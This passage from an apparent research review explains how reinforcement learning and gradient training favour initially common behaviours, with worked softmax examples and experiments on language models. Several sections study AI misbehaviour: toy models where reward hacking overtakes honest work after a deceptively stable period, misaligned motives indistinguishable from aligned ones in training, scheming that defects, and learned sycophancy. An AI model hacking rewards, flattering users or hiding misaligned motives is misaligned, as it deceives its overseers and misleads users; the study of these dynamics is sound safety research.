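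The competition could also shut out in-context learning completely. Once a model had fully learned the final strategy, in-context learning did not appear even when the data allowed both. Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified loss:

(*E*_context + *μ*) × *E*_final + *α*‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖².

The two *E* terms are the strategies' errors. Each strategy consists of three vectors, and the two strategies share two of them. The third is *a* for in-context learning and *d* for the final strategy, and here *α* sets how strongly the two strategies compete. In simulations, *d* had eight times as many entries as *a*, which made the final strategy slower to learn. If *μ* is above zero, in-context learning forms first but can't remove all the loss by itself, so the final strategy later replaces it. If *μ* is zero, in-context learning forms first and stays.

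In one experiment, researchers removed a disadvantage of in-context learning. Normally, the input contained a different drawing of the character to be labelled, which made the match harder. When they used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted, and it didn't decline in a 12-layer model either. In-context learning, which formed first, kept its place when the competing strategy was about equally good and lost it only when that strategy was eventually better.

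### A maze agent that changes its policy

Reinforcement learning can also displace established behaviour. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the others. The longer the mouse took, the smaller the reward.

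The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. It kept each policy for a long time and then changed quickly. At each change, its *regret* (how far its expected reward fell short of the best possible) dropped sharply and its complexity rose.

The measure of complexity was the local learning coefficient, *λ*, which is low when many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. Over 25 runs, its average estimate was about 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. In the theory, learning from *n* episodes favours the policy with the lowest value of

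*nG* + *λ* log *n*,

where *G* is the regret. A simple policy with more regret can therefore be ahead at first, but a complex one with less regret overtakes it at the size *n*\* for which

*n*\*/log *n*\* = (difference in *λ*)/(difference in *G*).

The first two policies differ in *λ* by about 98. If their regrets differed by 0.1, the change would come after about 8,900 episodes, and if they differed by 0.01, after about 114,000. These figures only illustrate the formula, because the theory describes an idealised form of Bayesian learning whose exact relation to gradient descent is unknown. Ordinary policy-gradient training adds another delay, because a better action is seldom reinforced if the agent rarely tries it.

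The training conditions affected how long a policy lasted and whether it appeared at all. When the cheese was placed randomly more often and slow routes lost less reward, some agents skipped the second policy entirely. When the cheese was always in the corner, agents learned to go there and still went there in tests with the cheese elsewhere. The corner policy had no regret during training, so training did not push the agent to replace it. The experiment tracked policies rather than circuits, and the later policies may have reused much of the earlier network.

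### Do these conditions hold in large language models?

The established circuits in these experiments lost their place when they left some error or penalty for training to reduce, a competing circuit with a lower error or penalty was still receiving some gradient, and training lasted long enough. Language models meet these conditions more fully in pretraining than in the shorter training that follows.

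Pretraining leaves plenty of residual error, because no model can predict text perfectly. It usually includes weight decay too, but the decay is much slower than in the grokking experiments. The optimiser AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. In Varma and colleagues' main experiments this was 0.1% per step, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, which are common in pretraining, halving would take about 23,000 steps. In RL, where learning rates near one millionth are common, it would take about 7 million steps with the same weight-decay setting. Weight decay alone is therefore unlikely to remove an unused circuit during RL.

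The residual can also disappear in RL. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, none has an advantage and the reward supplies no gradient. A disposition that never reduces the model's reward could then persist, like the maze agent's preference for the corner, even if a better one were possible.

It is harder to establish whether rival circuits in a language model differ enough in efficiency for one to displace another. Varma and colleagues expect large models to contain many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency, rather than one fast memorising group and one slow general group. One circuit might then replace another gradually, which would be easy to miss. Language also has many rare words and a few very common ones. In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, both a large number of classes and a moderately uneven distribution slowed the loss of in-context learning.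 They did not test large language models, but they suggest that this may be why nobody had reported such a loss in them.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) provide the most direct evidence from a large model. They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, and counted a training passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. Performance on related test questions often improved only later, and the delay was longer for harder material. During this delay, the routes that different passages took through the experts became more alike. But pretraining used most passages only about once, and a passage's loss could become low before the model had seen it. The delay therefore doesn't show that a general circuit replaced a memorising one. The experiment also did not identify the competing circuits.

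## Does reinforcement learning favour what a model already does?

Reinforcement learning favours what a model already does, at least in its simplest form, because the model learns most from the actions it tries most often. If two actions earn the same reward, ordinary policy-gradient training increases the share of the one that was more common at the start. But a well-known alternative update rule leaves their ratio unchanged.

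### The policy gradient

The simplest model of RL has one situation and a few possible actions. Each action *a* has an adjustable score *θₐ*, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities *π*(*a*) by dividing each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, as in a mixture-of-experts router.

If action *a* earns reward *r*(*a*), the average reward is *R* = Σ_b *π*(*b*)*r*(*b*). Raising *θₐ* by a small amount *ε* raises the probability of *a* by *ε* × *π*(*a*) × (1 − *π*(*a*)) and lowers the probability of every other action *b* by *ε* × *π*(*a*) × *π*(*b*). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives *ε* × *π*(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *R*). Gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to its effect, so

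growth of *θₐ* = *π*(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *R*).

The last bracket is the action's advantage, so this is the probability-times-advantage rule used earlier for the colour and shape circuits. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use this rule in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* to analyse how fast such policies learn.

An action's probability matters because the model has to try an action to learn from it. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) points out that a single attempt changes the chosen action's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *π*(*a*), so a rare action gets a larger update when the model tries it. This does little to help the rare action catch up, because with equal advantages, an action at 5% gets an update only about 6% larger per attempt than one at 10%, but the model tries it half as often.

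For two actions with the same reward, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities grows at the rate

(*π*₁ − *π*₂) × advantage.

Both factors are positive as long as action 1 is more likely and some worse action still has a chance of being chosen. The ratio therefore keeps rising. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues published the first proof of this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), and Geodesic later gave the shorter proof sketched here.

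### A worked example

Suppose that two actions succeed and earn 1, while a third fails and earns 0. The model starts by choosing them with probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The average reward is 0.15, so the advantages are 0.85, 0.85 and −0.15. The scores first move at the rates 0.085, 0.0425 and −0.1275. Following the equations in very small steps gives:

| Time | Failing action | Likelier good action | Rarer good action | Ratio of good actions |
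|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 2:1 |
| 6 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 3.2:1 |
| 13 | 10% | 79% | 11% | 7.2:1 |
| 64 | 1% | 94.6% | 4.4% | 21.5:1 |
| 530 | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% | 66:1 |

The probability of the rarer good action rises to about 13% and then falls below its starting value. The action succeeds every time the model tries it, and training never lowers its score. Its probability falls only because the other good action's score rises faster and the probabilities must sum to 1.

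In their proof, Barzdukas and colleagues use a transformation that makes the fourth row easy to check. They take the reciprocal of each exponential, exp(−*θ*), and show that the difference between the reciprocals of two equally rewarded actions never changes, as with the constant difference in the chains of three weights. Here the starting scores can be set so that the exponentials equal the probabilities, which makes the reciprocals 10, 20 and about 1.18. The first two must stay 10 apart. The changes in the scores always sum to zero, so the product of the three reciprocals stays at about 235. When the failing action is down to 1%, only 0.487, 10.487 and 46.1 satisfy both conditions, so the ratio of the two rewarded actions' probabilities is 10.487/0.487, or 21.5.

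Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the best actions end up sharing the probability or one of them gets all of it. In this idealised model, the two conserved quantities imply that the early leader gets all of it, given enough time. As the failing action disappears, its reciprocal grows without limit, so the leader's reciprocal must shrink to zero to keep the product constant. The rival's reciprocal can't fall below 10, so the ratio between the two good actions also grows without limit.

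### A different update rule

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, instead of how much it changes the scores. This cancels the factor *π*(*a*) in the growth of each score. The probabilities then follow

growth of *π*(*a*) = *π*(*a*) × (*r*(*a*) − *R*).

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to model how the shares of competing types in a population change. The probabilities of equally good actions grow by the same percentage, so the more common action still gains more in absolute terms. In the example, the model reaches 66%, 33% and 1%, which keeps the ratio between the first two at 2:1. Both rules maximise the same average reward, so the ratio grows under the other rule because of how the policy is parameterised and updated.

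In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) make the stronger claim that the goal of maximising expected reward itself causes concentration on a few outcomes, whatever the optimisation algorithm. But their theorem assumes ordinary gradient ascent on softmax scores, and the replicator equation is a counterexample to the wider claim.

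Their remedy, which follows from the same formula, is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome. In the worked example, the scores then start changing at rates of 0.8, 0.9 and −1.7, and the rarer good action catches up with the other until each has a probability of 50%. On a test grid with four equally good regions, a policy trained in the standard way settled mostly on one, while a policy trained with the rescaled rewards covered all four.

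*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) adapts the replicator equation to neural networks. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022) that the sampled version of this method has to correct for how rarely the model tries an action, which makes its updates noisier. In the ordinary policy gradient, this correction cancels out.

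Neither rule describes a language model exactly. A language model computes its scores from billions of shared weights, so an update that makes one answer likelier also changes the probabilities of others. The optimiser also rescales the updates. Researchers therefore have to measure how strongly reinforcement learning favours a real model's existing behaviour.

### Luck in sampling

The equations above use the average update, but real training estimates it from a limited number of attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that two good actions start with equal probabilities, and that in a group of four attempts, one succeeds by the first action and three fail. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75. With a learning rate of 1 and the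 update averaged over the group, the first action's score rises by about 0.19, while the second's doesn't change. The first action therefore starts the next round about 21% more likely than the second.

In Geodesic's simulations, larger batches and smaller learning rates reduced the spread between runs, because the sampled updates came closer to the average. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, found the same kind of symmetry-breaking in a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. Even when all the correct answers started out equally likely, the policy collapsed onto one of them at random.

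A rival that has become rare can also drop out of the data. At the stage of the worked example where the rarer good action has a probability of 4.4%, it appears in only about 30% of groups of eight. Groups without it can still raise the probability of the leading action. In about 92% of groups at this stage, all eight samples succeed, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Lochab and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible once an answer's probability is far below one divided by the group size, though "unlikely to be reversed" would be more exact, since a rare answer could still be sampled. But the reward does not favour restoring it, because any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum.

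GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the idealised one-problem case, this multiplies all the score changes by the same factor, so the policy follows the same path at a different speed. At 99% success, the policy moves about ten times as fast as it would without the division, but the ratio of the two good actions' probabilities is still 21.5:1.

### When the early leader earns less

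A higher starting probability can also outweigh a lower reward for a while. Mei and colleagues ran the exact policy gradient with three actions that earned 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 steps. When they swapped those two probabilities, the policy took more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. After the swap, the best action starts with the larger advantage, 0.85 against 0.75, but the second-best is five times as likely, so its score initially grows more than four times as fast.

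The policy did eventually find the best action, and Mei and colleagues prove that it always does in this setting, though it can take an extremely long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a "self-trapping" effect near a policy that almost always takes one inferior action. When the policy tries an even worse action, the advantage is negative, and the update that discourages that action also strengthens the dominant one and can at first make the best action even less likely.

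Geodesic's July 2026 toy models apply this to reward hacking. An honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks honestly. A hack always gets 1, and any other attempt gets 0. The policy learns the hack if the two approaches start out equally likely, but if the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns the honest approach first and moves to the hack later if training continues.

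The delay can make the policy look much safer than it is. Suppose honest attempts start at 10%, hacks at 2% and failures at 88%. Under the same equations, honest attempts rise above 90% after about 20 units of time. Hacks fall slightly below 2% and are still under 5% at time 290. They become as likely as honest attempts at about time 370 and reach 87% only 25 units later. Someone who stopped watching at time 290 would have seen a stable, honest policy for more than nine tenths of that time.

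Finite sampling makes the result less certain in both directions. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs sampled the hack early by chance and learned it, even though their start was safe under the average update. But a hack so rare that the model never tries it during training gets no reinforcement. A sufficiently good start could therefore prevent a hack within a limited training budget, even though in the idealised equations it can only delay one.

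The guarantee of eventual success is also specific to this kind of policy. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that draws a number from a bell curve and earns a reward for landing near a target, minus a penalty for effort. When the target is small and far from the agent's usual choices, hits are so rare that the effort penalty dominates learning. The agent can then settle near zero effort, which they call "quitting", although hitting the target would earn more. The agent's starting point can therefore determine where training ends, as well as how long it takes.

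### Motives that look the same in training

Reward usually depends on what a model does, not on why it does it. Geodesic represents this by replacing the three actions with three motives: an ineffective motive that usually fails, an aligned motive and a misaligned motive. The aligned and misaligned motives lead to the same actions with the same probabilities during training, but to different behaviour in new situations. Each motive's effective reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to, so these two motives receive equal reward and follow the same equations as the two good actions above.

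If the misaligned motive started at 10% and the aligned one at 5%, the misaligned motive would control about 95% of the model's behaviour by the time failures were down to 1%. Swapping the two starting values would give the opposite result. Geodesic compared several such starting values and found that the training success curves were identical. Only the model that started with more of the aligned motive behaved well in the new situations.

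This outcome requires the two motives to earn exactly the same reward. Geodesic notes that a model with a scheming motive may sometimes defect during training, which would earn it slightly less reward than an honest motive would. Honest motives could then grow stronger even if they started out much weaker, much as the hack eventually overtook the honest approach.

The model also treats motives as separate components that take turns determining actions, each producing a fixed pattern of behaviour. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built language models that approximate such mixtures. In an ordinary language model, however, training could change the behaviour a motive produces as well as how often it determines the action, or several motives could contribute to the same action.

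### How one task can hold up another

The examples so far involve several solutions to one task. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes how an early lead can also affect separate tasks. This happens when the tasks interfere with each other inside a shared network and the model's own behaviour supplies the training data.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each situation. The policy has separate parameters for each situation, plus a shared one that shifts it towards the same action in both. Changing the shared parameter to improve the policy in one situation therefore makes it worse in the other.

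Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the probabilities of choosing the right action in the two situations, and write *g*₁ for *J*₁(1 − *J*₁) and *g*₂ for *J*₂(1 − *J*₂). Under the policy gradient,

growth of *J*₁ = 2*g*₁² − *g*₁*g*₂,

growth of *J*₂ = 2*g*₂² − *g*₁*g*₂.

The squared term is each task's contribution to its own learning, and the product term is the interference between the tasks. If *J*₁ is 0.30 and *J*₂ is 0.05, the first task improves at a rate of 0.078 while the second gets worse at a rate of 0.005. The tasks are symmetric and have equal rewards, so the difference arises only because the policy is already better at the first.

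Supervised training on the right answers would improve both tasks from the same starting point, at rates of about 0.095 and 0.057. The interference is just as strong as in RL, but every example of the second task produces a large error. In RL, the model takes the right action on the second task only once in 20 attempts, so most attempts contain no success to learn from.

The stalled task usually recovers once the policy has mastered the other, because a mastered task has almost no gradient and stops interfering. But by then the policy may have become very poor at the stalled task, so progress restarts slowly. With *J*₁ at 0.99 and *J*₂ at 0.01, total performance improves over 600 times more slowly than with both at 0.5. When Schaul and colleagues increased the number of tasks to eight, the policy tended to learn them one after another, with each plateau longer than the last.

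Gradient starvation can produce a similar learning curve, but it does so because the leading feature removes the error that the other features would also have learned from. In ray interference, each task keeps its own reward, but updates for the leading task change shared weights in ways that worsen performance on the lagging task, which succeeds too rarely to counteract them. Schaul and colleagues could remove the effect by giving each task its own parameters or by collecting the data with a policy that chose actions at random.

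Related effects occur in language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that easy problems can hinder progress on hard ones. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar "negative interference" between problems.

### What weakens the effect

A lead grows more slowly as the model succeeds more often, because the advantage of every successful action approaches zero as the average reward approaches the maximum. Mei and colleagues prove that the remaining shortfall in reward shrinks only in proportion to 1/time. In the worked example, the ratio of the good actions reaches 21.5:1 after 64 units of time, but takes more than 460 further units to triple. An ordinary training run may therefore end long before the leading action has all the probability. The slowdown doesn't reduce the lead that has already built up, however.

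An entropy bonus restores balance. It adds *τ* times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and *τ* sets the strength of the bonus. The best policy then chooses each action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*r*(*a*)/*τ*), regardless of where training began. With *τ* = 0.2, the two good actions in the example would each end at about 49.8%.

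The bonus also favours wrong actions, which is a serious problem when there are many of them. With one right answer, a million wrong ones and the same *τ*, the right answer would be only about 148 times as likely as each wrong one, so the best policy would almost always be wrong. Avoiding this would require a much weaker bonus, which would restore lost answers more slowly. The speed Mei and colleagues can guarantee is proportional to both *τ* and the probability of the rarest action. In Qu and colleagues' experiments on hard problems, an entropy bonus made the language model's choices increasingly random without making more of the problems solvable.

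Another common method subtracts *β* times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference, usually the policy before RL. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

*π*\*(*a*) ∝ *π*₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*),

where *π*₀ is the starting policy. Equally rewarded actions keep their original ratio. With *β* = 0.2, the example would end at about 64%, 32% and 4%. The KL penalty therefore prevents share growth but preserves the head start, whereas the entropy bonus removes both. If the starting policy already strongly prefers one of several equally good answers, so does the policy that the penalty favours. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that such concentrated targets are typical when correct answers earn equal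 rewards or the penalty is weak.

A strong enough KL penalty can also make honest work's early lead over hacking permanent, whereas without a penalty the lead only delays hacking. In the earlier illustration, the honest approach started five times as likely as the hack. With *β* = 0.2, the extra reward for hacking multiplies the hack's probability relative to honest work by only exp(0.2/0.2), or about 2.7, so honest work stays ahead however long training lasts. The policy would end at about 59% honest attempts, 32% hacks and 9% failures. With *β* = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and hacks would make up about 92% of attempts. The stronger penalty also preserves more of the starting model's failures.

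How much a strong KL penalty reduces success depends on the task. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), it preserved varied solutions on one language-model task with no loss of success. On another, the model trained with the penalty solved only about 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% when training instead replayed correct solutions found earlier. Developers also don't always use these safeguards. Qu and colleagues leave out both the entropy and the KL term by default.

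## What has been measured in language models under reinforcement learning?

How common a trait is before RL largely determines whether RL can amplify it at all, but is a much weaker predictor of whether the trait then grows or shrinks. RL has amplified some initially common traits and eliminated others. Most of the measured changes are consistent with selection by reward. Testing share growth requires comparing traits that earn the same reward, and few experiments do this.

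### Accounting for a change in a trait

Soubki and colleagues track traits through training with the Price equation, Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*], where *T* is the average level of a trait. An update multiplies each input-output pair's probability by *ω* and changes its trait score from *s* to *s* + Δ*s*, so the average level goes from E[*s*] to E[*ωs*] + E[*ω* Δ*s*]. Because the probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update, *ω* averages 1, and E[*ωs*] − E[*s*] is therefore the covariance of *ω* and *s*.

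Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. The trait's level rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the covariance is 0.05. The other term, which Soubki and colleagues call transmission, is zero here. It may not be zero for a trait inside the model, such as how strongly its activations point in a certain direction, because training can rotate that direction and so change the score the same text gets.

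Trait hitchhiking is when a trait that the reward doesn't target becomes more or less common because training changes the probability of outputs that show it. The comparison is with Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which developed floppy ears although he bred them only for tameness. Under this definition, a trait that spread only because it was already common would also count as a hitchhiker.

The equation requires the model from both before and after an update. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a form of accounting, not a way to forecast training.

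### Separating reward from a head start

The covariance can be split further, with a standard rule of probability, into a part that depends on reward and a part that doesn't. If *r* is the reward,

Cov(*ω*, *s*) = Cov(E[*ω*|*r*], E[*s*|*r*]) + E[Cov(*ω*, *s*|*r*)].

The term with the two averages is selection by reward. It is positive if outputs with higher rewards gain probability and also show the trait more often. The remaining term compares outputs that received the same reward, and share growth can appear only in this term.

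Suppose the trait is choosing the likelier of the two successful actions in the earlier example, which started at 10% and 5%. The equal-reward term accounts for only about 8% of the trait's growth at the start, about a third when failures are down to 10%, and about two thirds when they are down to 1%, though growth is very slow by then. Under the natural policy gradient, the equal-reward term is always zero because actions with the same reward grow by the same percentage.

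A positive equal-reward term in a language model would not prove self-reinforcement. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a trait that helps on one problem may spread to others where it doesn't affect the reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another method, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantitatively describes the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and checked it on several RL setups. While the Price equation measures how much a trait changed, Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to identify which pressures changed it, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait. It is also meant to let people measure pressures they now argue about in words. A pressure found this way would count as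 self-reinforcement only if it also acted among equally rewarded outputs.

### Sycophancy

Soubki and colleagues tested their approach on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person. The model earned a reward only for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the suggestion. The suggestion was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run.

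They then asked the trained models 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints, and measured how much more often a model picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested it. After 100 updates, this effect was close to zero in the runs where hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time. One of the three runs where hints had been right half the time followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of the three runs at 75% and two of the three at 90%.

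This pattern fits selection by reward. The questions had four options, judging by the published example, so following a hint that is right 25% of the time would earn no more reward on average than guessing at random.

But reward doesn't explain why runs with the same hint accuracy ended so differently. Always following hints that are right 75% of the time earns a reward on 75% of questions, whereas a model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly. The runs that followed hints had apparently settled on the worse strategy, at least for as long as training lasted. In the softmax equations, a strategy that starts out more common can likewise stay more common for a long time while earning less reward. But the experimenters didn't vary how often the model followed hints at the start, so the difference between runs may have come from luck in sampling.

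The Price estimate, averaged over the runs, came within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition. Since the Price equation must hold exactly, this agreement shows that a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. It isn't evidence for any particular explanation of the sycophancy.

### Patterns inside the model

The same team also tracked traits inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, while it learned to solve school maths problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns. From the 32,768 patterns in one layer, they chose the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation.

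Over 20 updates, the positively correlated patterns generally became stronger and the negatively correlated ones weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The uncorrelated patterns, which are the experiment's closest approximation to an equal-reward comparison, mostly stayed near their starting levels and showed no general tendency to grow. But Soubki and colleagues didn't compare common uncorrelated patterns with rare ones, so they could have missed a small advantage for the common ones.

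These internal traits are activation patterns, not circuits. To keep the transmission term at zero, the experimenters trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the weights that produce the patterns never changed. A pattern became stronger on average because training the later layers changed the text the model wrote, and the new text activated the pattern more. A circuit can therefore become more active without any change to its weights. A habit may also stay equally common in a model's outputs while a different circuit takes over producing it.

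### How rare is too rare?

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) provides the clearest case of a starting frequency predicting a result. Its experiments counted how often each small model took a rewarded action before RL, and the counts predicted which runs would learn that action. One action was so rare that RL appeared unable to discover it, but the count predicted that about half of the runs would learn it with four times the usual training, and most with eight times. Of 20 longer runs, 15 learned it, compared with a prediction of 15.1.

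For an action ten times rarer again, the count implies that half of the runs would need about 40 times the usual training. The training needed would then grow in proportion to the action's rarity. The softmax policy gradient has the same property, because a rare action's probability grows at a rate proportional to its square. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, an action ten times rarer would need only a fixed amount of extra time. The 40-fold figure is a prediction, not a measurement, but the 15 successes suggest the count can be trusted at least over a shorter range.

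The relationship held across different learning rates, optimisers and forms of GRPO, in a total of 910 runs. A lower learning rate or plain SGD multiplied the count a run needed by two to three, and a KL penalty multiplied it by about 1.5. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is much smaller than a commercial language model.

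Repeating the training problems also affected the result. When the model saw each problem eight times, its chance of taking the winning action on new problems grew 2.5-fold after 100 steps. Without repeats, it fell to 0.7 of its starting value. An action that starts at the same frequency in two runs can therefore become more common in one and less common in the other.

In all these cases, the actions received more reward than the alternatives, so reward selected them, and their starting frequency determined how soon selection could begin. Other features of training also matter. For example, in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking.

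### From single answers to strategies

A language model hardly ever writes the same long solution twice, so a single answer's frequency means little. The relevant frequency is that of a method or style that many answers share. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation that covers this case. Apart from noise, one update changes the probability of answer *i* by

Δ*π*(*i*) = *η* × *π*(*i*) × *f*(*i*),

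where *η* is the learning rate. This has the form of the replicator equation, but *f*(*i*) depends on more than the answer's own reward. It adds up the effects of all the answers the model learns from, each weighted by its probability, by how well it did, and by a factor *K* for how far learning from that answer raises the probability of answer *i*.

Suppose reinforcing an answer strengthens all answers that use the same method equally and has no effect on the others. If method A accounts for 10% of attempts and method B for 5%, and both always succeed, then *f* is twice as large for answers that use method A as for answers that use method B. Method A's share of the successes therefore grows, as the more likely action's share did in the softmax example.

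The result depends on *K*, which is hard to measure in a large model. If learning from one method helped the other method as much as itself, both would grow by the same percentage, and neither would gain on the other. Solutions by the rarer method might be more alike, so that learning from one helps more with the others, which could offset their smaller number. The equation shows how some strategies could gain share in a language model, but it doesn't establish that they do.

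### Common, or well suited to the problem?

When RL makes a way of reasoning more common, the reason may be that the model already used it often or that it solves the problems best. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) built a task that let them control both factors. The task was modular arithmetic with the numbers renamed as arbitrary symbols, so that the model couldn't simply rely on methods it already knew. In an *evaluation* problem, the model applied a series of operations to a given number. In an *inversion* problem, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards or backwards on either kind of problem, but working forwards suits evaluation and working backwards suits inversion.

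The experimenters fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, on backward solutions, or on an equal mixture, with the method for each problem chosen at random. All the copies then solved about 80% of short problems. During RL on longer problems, the forward-only models levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only models at about 50%, while the mixed models reached at least 95%. The mixed models had learned to use each method on the problems that suited it. They also learned to carry out the methods somewhat more accurately, which can't be measured by counting how often each method appears.

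The single-method models made essentially no progress on the kind of problem that didn't suit their method, and in no run did RL produce a method that fine-tuning hadn't already supplied.

To study amplification directly, Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained mixed models on sets in which evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the total. In each case, the fraction of forward solutions ended up matching the fraction of evaluation problems. In the 90% run, forward reasoning rose from about half of solutions to about nine tenths. Accuracy was nearly perfect in all three settings, which suggests that this rise was not a habit reinforcing itself. If frequency had been the cause, forward reasoning should have spread to the inversion problems too and lowered accuracy there.

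This is good evidence of selection by reward. But both methods started out equally common, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if the better method for a problem starts at 5% and the worse one at 95%.

### The word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step. The word became several times more frequent as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and some people took this as a sign that RL had taught the model to reconsider its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced where the word came from, using 120 versions of openly released models.

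RL rarely introduced the word. In 18 runs that applied RL directly to base models that hardly used it, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still hardly used the word afterwards. The word usually came from training data instead. In OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from every stage, it was nearly absent after the main pretraining and appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after a later stage that included examples of reasoning.

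The table gives the number of occurrences per 1,000 tokens in five of the runs.

| Starting model | RL training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-Reasoner | below 0.01 | 0.29 |
| MiMo-7B | RL-Zero | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| OLMo-3 7B | RL-Zero | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, after fine-tuning on the word | GRPO | 7.52 | 0 |

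The first four rows fit the idea that RL amplifies what is already there, but in the last row, the highest starting frequency fell to zero. Kou and colleagues had fine-tuned that model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait". After 400 steps of RL, the word didn't occur once in more than three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

The word disappeared again when the experimenters repeated the run with a limit of 8,192 tokens, even from answers that finished within the limit. They raised the limit because almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached the original limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so RL favoured shorter answers, which might have had less room for reconsideration. The word also disappeared from a model fine-tuned on only 64 such solutions, where it began nearly five times as frequent, at 1.60 occurrences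 per 1,000 tokens.

These results contradict any general rule that frequent traits grow under RL. They don't show what happens at equal reward, because the experiment doesn't establish whether solutions with the word were right as often as solutions without it. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the neutral opening "Next" instead, RL reduced that word to 12% of its earlier frequency. So part of the loss may come from RL undoing a style that a short round of fine-tuning had just added.

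The RL recipe also matters. Starting from the OLMo-3 base model, the experimenters ran their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 400 steps. The word's frequency fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times in the run that OLMo-3's developers released. Both runs started from the same model, so that model's use of the word can't explain why the frequency fell in one and rose in the other.

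Where the word did spread, it was at least partly useful. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, some with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. After an error, it appeared 47.1% of the time before RL and 73.7% after RL. When there was no error, it appeared 19.9% of the time before RL and 25.4% after. Most of the increase came where rechecking could change the answer, as selection by reward would produce. The smaller increase after correct steps might be the habit spreading to places where it doesn't help.

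Such measurements also depend heavily on method. When the experimenters sampled OLMo-3's answers at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose likely words more often, the trained model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of about 12. They also had a language model judge whether sentences from before and after RL really revised an earlier step, and it got the direction of the change wrong. By its labels, the share of sentences that did so fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, but by the experts' labels it rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

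### Towards an equal-reward test

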